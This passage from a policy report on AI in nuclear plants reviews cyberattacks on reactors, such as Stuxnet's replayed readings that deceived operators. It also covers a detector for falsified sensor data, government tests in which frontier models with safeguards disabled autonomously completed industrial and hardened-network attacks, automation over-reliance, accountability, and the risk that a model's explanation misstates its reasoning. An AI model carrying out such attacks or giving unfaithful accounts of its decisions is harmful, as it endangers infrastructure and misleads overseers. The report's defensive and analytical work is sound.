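| December 2014 | Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), South Korea | Business computers | Leak of data that officials called non-sensitive |
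| April 2016 | Gundremmingen power plant, Germany | Office computers and a system for modelling the movement of fuel rods | None reported |
| June 2017 | Chernobyl, Ukraine | Automatic radiation monitoring | Disruption of the monitoring and the website |
| September 2019 | Kudankulam power plant, India | Administrative network | Collection of information |

The attack on Natanz with the malicious program Stuxnet is the only one known to have taken over control equipment at a nuclear site. Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges and has no reactor. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that the program had probably been in development since at least 2005 and was first installed there in 2009. Media reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has openly claimed responsibility. As Vasili and colleagues recount, the program replayed recorded normal readings to the monitoring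 system while it disrupted the machinery, so anyone who trusted the screens would have thought the plant was running well.

Stuxnet showed that a determined state can cross an air gap and deceive the operators behind it. The attack appears to have required years of preparation and detailed knowledge of one facility. It is unclear whether AI will make such attacks much easier to prepare.

The Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by chance, while spreading among unpatched Windows machines across the world. It entered the plant's network through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display and the plant's process computer for several hours. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and analogue instruments were still available. If an AI that depended on the same network had been running the reactor, the AI and the people supervising it might have lost their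 data at the same moment.

In South Korea and India, the intruders apparently reached only business systems. The malware at Kudankulam was meant for surveillance and data collection. India's nuclear operator first denied the attack and later confirmed it, so the public record may be incomplete. Some lists of cyber incidents also include Browns Ferry and Hatch, two American plants where accidental network and software faults caused shutdowns.

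In June 2026, Fuming Jiang, who directs the IAEA's office for coordinating safety and security, told NDTV that "there has been hacking of nuclear power plants" and that the agency was helping countries to prevent it. The quoted remark does not identify any plants or indicate that intruders reached reactor controls, so it is consistent with the record above and need not imply an undisclosed disaster. In the same NDTV report, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that nuclear plants already had "a lot" of AI in design, safety and operations. He promised that the IAEA's experts would always supervise its own AI tools.

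Earlier that year, Poland's government had been investigating whether Iran was behind an attempted cyberattack on a nuclear research centre. In July, a cyberattack took a small power plant in Britain offline for four days. Michael Shanks, a British energy minister, called it a "small-scale energy generator", according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Britain's nuclear power stations are all too large to fit that description.

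The British case is still relevant to small reactors. The attackers reportedly targeted industrial controllers, the devices that run pumps, valves and other machinery. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* cites American officials who say Iranian-linked groups rely on simple lapses, such as controllers left exposed to the internet with their original passwords. They add that the owners are often small utilities with few or no security staff. A licensed reactor would face much stricter requirements, but the few people on site at a microreactor might also be slow to notice and repair the damage.

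### Detecting false readings at PUR-1

Vasili and colleagues used real data to test a defence against replayed readings. In their scenario, someone pressed the emergency shutdown button at PUR-1 and the control rods dropped, but the screens still showed a reactor at high power. To fake this, they took 20 seconds of steady readings from before the shutdown and repeated them for 100 seconds. They made six versions of the attack, falsifying one signal in the simplest and six in the hardest.

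The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learned from normal operation only: 47 recordings of complete runs, each about an hour and a half long, and 24 recordings of emergency shutdowns, each about 13 minutes long. The researchers set some of these aside to check the training. Because the network has learned how the signals normally move together, it rebuilds normal readings well and contradictory readings badly. It works with nine signals, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and calculates every second:

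error = average gap between the actual and the rebuilt readings over the last 10 seconds

If the error exceeds a threshold, a second program looks for the signals responsible. It replaces a signal with the behaviour expected during a shutdown, measures how much the error changes, and averages the result over different combinations of the other signals. A signal that keeps adding to the error is probably false.

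With the threshold at 0.15, the detector correctly classified 97 per cent of seconds in normal operation and at least 96 per cent in each of the six attacks. The second program correctly identified 95 to 99 per cent of the duration of each falsified signal. It could not identify which signals were false during the first 10 seconds, because a real shutdown had not yet changed the readings enough.

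The 96 per cent accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because each attack recording lasted about 800 seconds and the attack took up only 100 of them. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05, accuracy in normal operation fell to 65 per cent, which means false alarms about 35 per cent of the time. At 0.25, accuracy for the attack on a single signal fell to 86 per cent, no better than never raising an alarm. The identification of the false signals is the stronger result.

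The test also favored the defender in two ways. Three of the nine signals, which record whether each control rod is moving in, moving out or still, were always genuine, so there were always true readings that the false ones could contradict. The second program also had a good description of what a shutdown should look like, which it would lack if an attack came during a fault that nobody had recorded. Vasili and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to avoid it.

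An earlier detector from the same group predicted one critical signal and compared the prediction with the actual reading. It worked only if the attacker didn't know which signal that was. The newer design removes that weakness, but a cleverer attacker might well find another. The study measures only the detector's performance and doesn't estimate how badly a diagnostic or control model would go wrong given the same false readings. A licensee would need to know that before letting such a model act.

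### What frontier models changed in 2026

AI can carry out cyberattacks as well as be the target of them, and the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, became much better at carrying them out in 2026. The best public evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models.

AISI tests models on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to complete a chain of attack steps without human help. Most imitate company networks, but one, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026. The model got stuck in the parts that resemble an office network, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model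 was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

That caution proved justified within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The same page also reports progress on shorter tasks. The previous November, AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months, which is slightly less than threefold growth a year. In February, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

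Three successes in ten suggest that models have some ability to attack specialised industrial equipment, but do not show that a model could sabotage a nuclear plant. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. It faced neither a one-way link nor a protection system that could shut the process down.

In December, AISI reported on a much harder company network called Zero Energy, which has modern protections and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

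The models succeeded after AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let them start further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

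Companies restrict what customers can do with their models, but the restrictions may not delay attackers for long. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra in its Critical category for cyber capability. In OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, this means that the model, with suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, to gain similar abilities during 2027.

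*The AI Security Landscape*, a statement by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, takes a less alarmed view. It argues that recent cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend rather than an unexpected jump, but agrees that they pose credible risks to critical infrastructure. The disagreement hardly matters for a nuclear licensee, because a plant has to be safe for decades and even a steady trend would take attackers far beyond their present abilities in that time.

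Evidence from real attacks on industrial systems is still limited. In January 2026, attackers used Claude to find the monitoring interfaces of a Mexican water utility but failed to break into its operating controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The article also covers tests by Frenos, a security company with an interest in selling protection, in which leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems about nine times out of ten. However, Frenos supplied the information the models needed, and the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

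At an ordinary nuclear plant, all this mainly threatens the office network, which is as far as the intruders at Kudankulam got. AI could make such intrusions easier and more frequent. It could also help intruders understand the engineering documents they steal, which would shorten the preparation that an attack like Stuxnet requires. But AI could not send a command through a one-way link. A remote control centre would be much more exposed, because it resembles a company network and needs a working connection to the reactors.

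### What AI does for the defence

Defenders have the same tools, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding flaws with the help of recent models. UKRI's *AI chatbot to help cybersecurity teams protect infrastructure* describes a chatbot that University of Warwick researchers have built for security teams that protect industrial control systems. Fan Zhang of the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted by the IAEA, expects AI to make early detection and response "realistically achievable" without replacing the workforce.

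The IAEA began a research project on detecting cyberattacks in 2016. Its partners used a simulated plant to produce data and trained models to spot the small anomalies left by an attack. The IAEA's *Improving computer security anomaly detection techniques through coordinated research projects* argues that false readings could lead operators to take the wrong action, and that only automatic detection could inform them correctly. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) describes similar tests on a loop of hot liquid sodium, which imitates part of an advanced reactor.

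AI that detects cyberattacks has an advantage over AI that controls the plant autonomously because it only needs to read data. It can receive that data through a one-way link, so an intruder who takes it over can hide an attack or raise false alarms but cannot operate any equipment. A licensee could therefore use AI for defence without giving any AI control over the plant.

Finding flaws is less useful to a nuclear plant than to other organisations, because the plant takes longer to fix them. The NCSC advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A nuclear licensee may need weeks or months to show that a change to important equipment is safe, and some repairs have to wait until the reactor is shut down. If AI lets an attacker and the plant find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker can exploit it long before the plant is able to fix it.

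Steffenson proposes depending less on winning that race. Engineers should identify the functions that cannot be allowed to fail and put the worst failures "out of digital reach". For instance, a pump motor can be built so that it physically cannot exceed a safe speed, whatever the software commands. Steffenson's aim is to limit the consequences of even the most sophisticated attack without disconnecting everything. The approach suits reactors well, since many already have such mechanical limits, but someone has to work through each plant's equipment in detail and decide which failures matter most.

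In more than twenty years of known intrusions, no attacker is publicly known to have taken control of a power reactor, and sceptics of the cyber risk can cite this as evidence that isolation has largely held. But the record is limited as evidence about autonomy because it includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, and it comes from plants whose controls were isolated, often analogue, and supervised by a crew on site. Giving an AI control over a connected reactor would change the conditions that produced this record.

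Methods for securing AI in nuclear plants are at an early stage. In April 2025, the IAEA approved a research project to find the main vulnerabilities of such systems and develop ways to protect them. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to submit proposals, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. The project is also meant to help countries become informed buyers of AI, able to ask suppliers where the training data came from and who can change the model after delivery.

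## Over-reliance on automation

Most plans for AI in a nuclear plant rely on a person to notice when it is wrong, whether because an intruder has tampered with it or because it has made a mistake. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, doubt that people will keep noticing. They argue that as automation improves, the person who must take over when it fails becomes less practised and less alert. Experiments in aviation and medicine support much of this argument, but researchers disagree about whether it holds for the licensed crews of nuclear plants.

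### The ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic paper on this problem and deals mainly with industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. She added that operators are also asked to check that the automation is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than a person.

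Even a highly motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Taking over is also hard, because operators lose skills they don't use, and they seldom use theirs when the automation works well. When they do have to take over, the situation is usually abnormal, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. A licensee that automates to save on staff could therefore have to spend some of the savings on training.

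Bainbridge was writing about ordinary controllers, but AI extends the problem to diagnosis and planning, which earlier automation largely left to people. Adelard expects that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can recognise faults in the AI as they emerge, as well as faults in the plant. Bye asks whether operators can still intervene after a long time spent only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never done the work by hand will even be able to review it.

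### How over-reliance would appear in a control room

The following examples are invented. In each, an AI watches a plant's cooling system, diagnoses faults and adjusts some of the valves.

Operators tend to become complacent and check less when an AI performs well. If it has spotted every worn pump for eleven months, they may stop looking at the vibration readings themselves, and when it misses one, they miss it too. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, points out that people come to treat the lack of a warning from an AI as evidence that nothing is wrong, when it may only reflect gaps in the training data.

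Operators may also follow wrong advice. For example, an AI might report that a level sensor has failed and recommend ignoring it, and the crew might agree even though two other instruments point to a real leak. Stein describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but complied when the alert came. An operator's promise to question the AI is therefore weak evidence that they will.

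Operators' loss of awareness of the plant's state is harder to see, because nothing seems wrong. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an AI might gradually open a valve to make up for a small leak, keeping the water level normal. Once the valve can open no further, the AI hands control to an operator who has seen nothing unusual and must work out what happened before acting. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice affected the airspeed sensors, and the crew's decisions did not suit the emergency. Stein cautions against blaming automation bias alone, but sees the accident as a sign of how fragile skills shaped by automation can become.

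Operators' manual skills decay over years without practice. An operator who has not brought the reactor up to power by hand for five years may understand exactly what is happening and still act too slowly. Although an alarm can restore operators' attention in a moment, they cannot relearn a lost skill during an emergency.

When an AI only gives advice, the operators still work the equipment, so the main risks are that they check less and make wrong decisions. If the AI also takes control actions, they are more likely to lose track of what the plant is doing and get out of practice.

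### Experiments with wrong advice

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments on over-reliance. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), the wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent even among very experienced ones.

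Good AI advice does improve people's decisions. Stein cites an American trial in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Assuming the smaller gain, clinicians would be less accurate on average with AI than without it if the biased model advised on more than about one case in five. Below that share, average accuracy would improve, but the patients whose cases the biased model handled would still be worse off. In another trial, on chest pain, advice from the language model GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another.

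A study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses (numbers from Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong*, 2025) linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the researchers concluded that organisations need to test the algorithm and its users together, including with an algorithm that performs badly. A licensee can't predict how its crew will perform from a vendor's accuracy figure alone.

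Some experiments probably exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak effects. Licensed operators are much more like these experts than like the online workers. But the radiologists were experts too, so expertise does not fully protect against automation bias.

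There is little direct evidence about nuclear operators using AI diagnosis. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that diagnostic models have performed well but that there has been little discussion of how to present their results to operators.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that as the degree of automation (DOA) increases, people and machines together will perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

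Their team tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when a machine does more of a task, or when it chooses and carries out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 (the measure always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises).

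| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 (borderline significance) |

The trade-off was steepest in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in those experiments, though at most three of them measured such performance. A tool that identifies a failing pump would be analysing information, which is safer, while one that recommends switching to the other pump would be choosing an action, even if an operator makes the switch.

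In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They doubt that a laboratory task students can learn in a few hours reveals much about running a complex plant.

In 2002, licensed crews at the Halden project carried out procedures manually or with one of three degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, report that awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and that crews did not handle failures any worse.

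The gain in awareness was statistically fragile. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives an effect size of 0.30 for a straight-line trend across the four conditions, where 1 would mean that the degree of automation explained all the relevant variation. The overall comparison implies an effect size of only about 0.11 and was on the edge of statistical significance.

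Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. The crews faced a relief valve that would not close, much as at Three Mile Island, but the procedure system itself kept working. Automation that works correctly could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were at that moment. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The operators did rate themselves as more out of touch as automation increased (effect size 0.20), which fits the lumberjack effect.

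The Halden slides describe another experiment, from 2009, in which automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when something failed. A first screening marked 17 cases as probably showing operators who had lost track of the plant's state, and 127 as not. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In a French simulator experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people dealt with failures, but the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automation.

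The Halden work is good evidence that automation does not quickly confuse an expert crew, but weak evidence about complacency and skill decay, because these develop over months or years and a simulator study lasts only days. The decisive experiment would give licensed crews an automated adviser that worked well for a year and then have it fail without warning.

### When a more accurate adviser is no safer

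Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a control room receives 1,000 recommendations from an AI. The number of errors that get past the crew is:

errors that get through = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that the crew misses

| | Less accurate adviser | More accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 (5 per cent) | 10 (1 per cent) |
| Share the crew catches | 90 per cent | 50 per cent |
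| Errors that get through | 5 | 5 |

The second adviser makes a fifth as many errors, but just as many get through because the crew has become less careful. If the crew caught only 30 per cent of them, seven of its ten errors would get through, making it more dangerous than the first adviser. It would still save the crew a lot of work, since they would have far fewer errors to correct.

The drop from 90 to 50 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured it in a nuclear control room. But a catch rate of 50 per cent is plausible, given that very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. The errors that remain in a good model may also be harder to spot, because developers fix the obvious ones first. Stein therefore thinks the important question is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors, not just whether it will make any.

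### Slow work

Over-reliance can occur outside emergencies, including in safety analyses that can take engineers and regulators months. Stein is concerned about what happens when they read an AI's summary, or its list of possible problems, before forming their own view.

Slow work offers some protection because reviewers have time to think, several people usually examine an important decision, and they have to write down their reasons. But someone who has used a reliable tool for two years may stop opening the documents behind its summaries, and a written justification that repeats the AI's reasoning can look just like an independent one. *Trusting the Tool* adds that people who get fluent help from a language model feel that they understand a great deal but learn the least.

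Extra reviewers add little if they all start from the same AI summary, because they may all miss whatever it leaves out. Each may also assume someone else has checked. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had not flagged.

If applicants can use AI to produce a licence application in a day, as the US Department of Energy's test suggests, regulators may also need AI to keep up. If both use similar models, the regulator's model could overlook the same things as the applicant's. Stein notes that the US regulator's human-factors guidance covers licensees' use of automation but not the regulator's own use of AI in reviews.

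This part of the case rests mostly on analogy. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because few regulators use such tools on a large scale. An error in a safety analysis also leaves more time for correction than one in a control room, but if nobody finds it, it can become a latent failure in the plant.

### Trusting a sound system too little

People can also reject good advice, often because earlier false alarms have made them distrust it. Suppose an AI checks a pump every hour and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of checks, or about 88 times a year. If the pump has one real fault in that year, and the AI detects it, only one alarm in 89 is genuine. A crew could reasonably stop rushing to the pump, but would then probably respond slowly to the real fault.

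Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the AI miss more real faults. The absence of an alarm is then weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, just as operators become more inclined to rely on it. The same crew could therefore ignore the AI's alarms and still trust it too much when it gives none.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with West Point cadets. The public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not cover problems that the AI failed to mention, which may be the more common danger when automation is reliable. Other research, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, found that people penalise a machine more heavily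 than a human expert for the same error rate. One conspicuous mistake could therefore lead a crew to ignore an AI that is usually right.

This weakens the case for autonomy as well as the case against it. A tool that spots small leaks early does not help if operators dismiss its warnings. A good remedy therefore has to make operators better at distinguishing right advice from wrong, which simply telling them to be more suspicious of AI does not do.

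### Testing the remedies

Asking people to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported remedies. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It also takes time and cancels some of the labour savings expected from the AI. Stein would reserve it for conclusions that directly affect safety. In a control room, one operator could diagnose a fault from the instruments while another read the AI's answer. That would be hard to arrange at a remote centre where one person watched ten small reactors.

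Explanations are less dependable. In the trial with written cases, the biased model made clinicians 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI. With explanations, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An AI that pointed the operator to two gauges that would confirm a leak might therefore be more useful than one that wrote a persuasive paragraph about it.

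*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used automated advice more accurately when the system was transparent, meaning that it showed them more about what the automation was doing and why. Displaying the AI's confidence to show people when to be careful did not have this effect. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with a highly transparent system took a quarter less time to reach correct decisions than those with a moderately transparent one. Their trust depended on the system's reliability, not its transparency. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose how much to see did not further improve accuracy.

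*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on automation transparency with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. In two of them, displays showed what individual automatic devices were doing, and the crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. AI agents that plan and act would resemble the automation in the third experiment, so transparency may help least with the most autonomous systems.

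The word "transparency" also has two opposite meanings, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. Human-factors researchers usually mean automation whose workings the operator can see. In some other fields, transparent automation runs so smoothly that the user does not notice it. Boeing deliberately chose the second approach for a flight-control function on its 737 MAX, which crashed twice. Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed the leading model for designing visible automation, which came from American military research, and found the evidence for it unconvincing. Its effects on workload were weak, and its effects on performance and trust were inconsistent.

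Small changes to the software can also affect how much operators rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. If operators can accept a control-room tool's advice with one click but must write an explanation to refuse it, some will accept advice they doubt.

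Practice without the AI is the most direct remedy for skill decay. Licensees could add simulator sessions in which the AI is missing or wrong. Stein reports that in aviation, exposing people to deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warning them that failures are possible, though it does not eliminate it. Stein recommends similar exercises for engineers and regulators, who would also need to keep the data, software and procedures for doing the work by hand. Neither kind of practice guarantees attention on a quiet night shift, when nobody expects a failure.

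Licensees could look for signs that people are checking the AI's recommendations less. Stein suggests tracking how often people accept the recommendations, how often they disagree and how thoroughly they verify. A high acceptance rate is ambiguous by itself, because it could mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an attempt to predict operators' responses to alarms on a simulated formaldehyde plant from existing control-system records, so that operators would not have to wear eye trackers or electrodes.

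The organisation can settle that question by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many its staff catch. Bye goes further with what he calls a "wild idea", which is to use language models' tendency to make things up and give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. That would be reckless in a live control room unless something else stopped the bad advice from reaching the equipment, and it could teach operators to distrust good advice. Planted errors are much safer on a simulator, or in a slow review where someone removes them before the work is final. They would also give the licensee a measured catch rate to replace the assumed 90 and 50 per cent.

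## Loss of accountability

When an AI's error gets past everyone who was supposed to catch it and causes damage, nuclear law is clear about who has to pay. It is less clear about who is accountable for a decision that a trained model made or shaped, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the model got it wrong.

Answering for a decision means explaining it, defending it and accepting the consequences, such as losing a licence or a job. A company can pay compensation without anyone answering for the decision, but then it may restart the plant without fixing the fault.

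### Who pays after an accident

The licensee has prime responsibility for the safety of a nuclear plant under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), which nearly every country with nuclear power has joined. Buying an AI from a supplier does not transfer that responsibility.

The main liability treaties, the Paris Convention (1960) and the Vienna Convention (1963), channel the public's compensation claims to the "operator", meaning the organisation that runs the plant, not the person at the controls. The operator must pay whether or not it was at fault, usually up to a limit in national law, and must hold insurance or other funds to cover claims.

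Suppose an AI misdiagnosed a leak and a release of radioactive material followed. A farmer who lost a crop would only have to show that the release caused the loss, not that the model was defective or that the control room should have noticed the error. The same would apply after most cyberattacks, because the treaties excuse the operator only for a few events such as armed conflict and civil war. Lawyers could dispute for years whether a foreign state's cyberattack was an act of armed conflict.

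The United States belongs to neither treaty, but its Price-Anderson Act (1957) has a similar effect. Victims may sue a supplier, but reactor owners pay for the insurance and the industry fund that cover whoever is liable.

Channelling helps victims, but it weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful. Under the treaties, a licensee can recover its payments only from an AI company whose contract expressly allows it or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. A small utility may struggle to get such a clause from a large AI company. The contract also determines who bears losses that the treaties don't cover, such as income lost while a reactor is shut down.

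### The person who takes the blame

The licensee's duty to pay does not determine which people answer for the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what an automated system did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447.

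Lawton, Morgan and colleagues made a related argument about medicine in 2024, warning that doctors could become "liability sinks" for AI, taking on legal responsibility for its mistakes because they have the final say over its recommendations. A doctor could avoid this by working out every case independently, but then the AI would save no time.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect because the liability treaties protect control-room staff from the public's compensation claims. But they can still lose their licences and jobs, and in serious cases they could face prosecution.

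After a fatal accident involving an automated system, the operator can be convicted while the company that designed the operator's job is never charged. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. The driver, who had been careless, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber, and nobody else at the company faced a criminal charge.

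Elish's idea can also become an excuse. An operator who ignores a clear alarm should answer for that, whether or not an AI was involved. It is fair to blame a supervisor for failing to stop an AI only if that person had the necessary information, the authority to intervene and enough time:

time before harm > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

In a hypothetical example, an AI starts to close a valve, and cooling will fall below its limit in 90 seconds. The supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice, 60 to work out what is happening and 30 to override the AI, for a total of 110 seconds. The supervisor therefore has the authority to override the AI but too little time to use it. A licensee could measure these times on a simulator before giving the AI control of the valve. If the tests showed a shortfall like this and the licensee gave the AI control anyway, the managers who approved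 the arrangement should answer for any resulting accident.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that handing decisions to autonomous systems makes it unclear whether designers, operators or owners are responsible. They distinguish four ways of combining people with AI in critical infrastructure. Their scheme suggests what each person could fairly be held accountable for, though it does not assign blame. The last column of the table lists these responsibilities.

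| Human role | What the person does | What the person could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Takes no part in routine decisions | Nothing at the time; the designers and whoever approved the system would answer |
| On the loop | Watches and can interrupt | Failing to interrupt, if there was time |
| In the loop | Approves each important action | The approval, if the information was adequate |
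| In command | Sets the AI's goals and limits | The goals and limits |

Sharma and Pursiainen would divide control between people and automation differently for different tasks. They would fully automate electrical adjustments that take milliseconds, but people should approve high-consequence decisions in advance. In an unexpected crisis, people should also set the goals and limits. This is sensible, but a system that switches between these arrangements needs a record of which one applied at each moment. Otherwise the supervisor and the designer could each claim that the other was in charge.

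### What an investigator would need

Suppose an AI slowed a cooling pump at three in the morning and the reactor shut down. To find out why, an investigator would need:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and the software around it
- the inputs as the model received them, with accurate times, including any that were missing or out of date
- the model's output, the command that reached the pump, and what the pump did
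- what the screens showed, and what the staff approved, changed or ignored
- the limits in force, and the name of whoever approved the last change to them or to the model
- the training data and test results for that version

Storage should be affordable for a power company. PUR-1's remote station takes 2 million readings a second, which at 4 bytes each would fill about 250 terabytes in a year without compression. Deciding in advance what to record is harder, especially when the sensors, the model and the network belong to different companies.

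With the right records, AI could make some investigations easier. Operators forget things under stress and may have reasons to slant their accounts, but an investigator can rerun a saved model on the same inputs. If it makes the same decision, the investigator can change one reading at a time to see when the decision changes, which nobody can do with a human operator. The investigator might find, for example, that the AI would have left a pump alone if one temperature sensor had read two degrees lower. The licensee would then know which sensor to examine.

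Investigators can rerun an AI system's decision only if someone has kept the exact model that made it. A model that keeps learning while in use may have changed by the next day. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may replace or retire the version involved. Language models often generate text partly at random, so an investigator might also need the random numbers used in the original run.

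Even a perfect replay may not explain why the model reacted as it did, because a trained model has no readable rule like a PID controller's. Adelard considers this opacity a major obstacle to hazard analysis, and it also limits what investigators can learn after an incident. They may find that an unusual combination of readings triggered the decision, but not which other combinations would do the same.

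American quality-assurance rules for safety-related equipment require a licensee to determine the cause of a significant fault and prevent the fault from happening again. If the cause lay in a model's training, the licensee might not be able to do either with confidence. It could retrain the model and test it on the same inputs, but a pass would not show that the weakness was gone. Taking away the AI's authority over the pump would be more reliable.

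### When a model's explanation is not the cause

An investigator could also ask a language model why it recommended slowing the pump. The model might generate a fluent and technically plausible answer, but the process that produced this answer may differ from the one that produced the recommendation.

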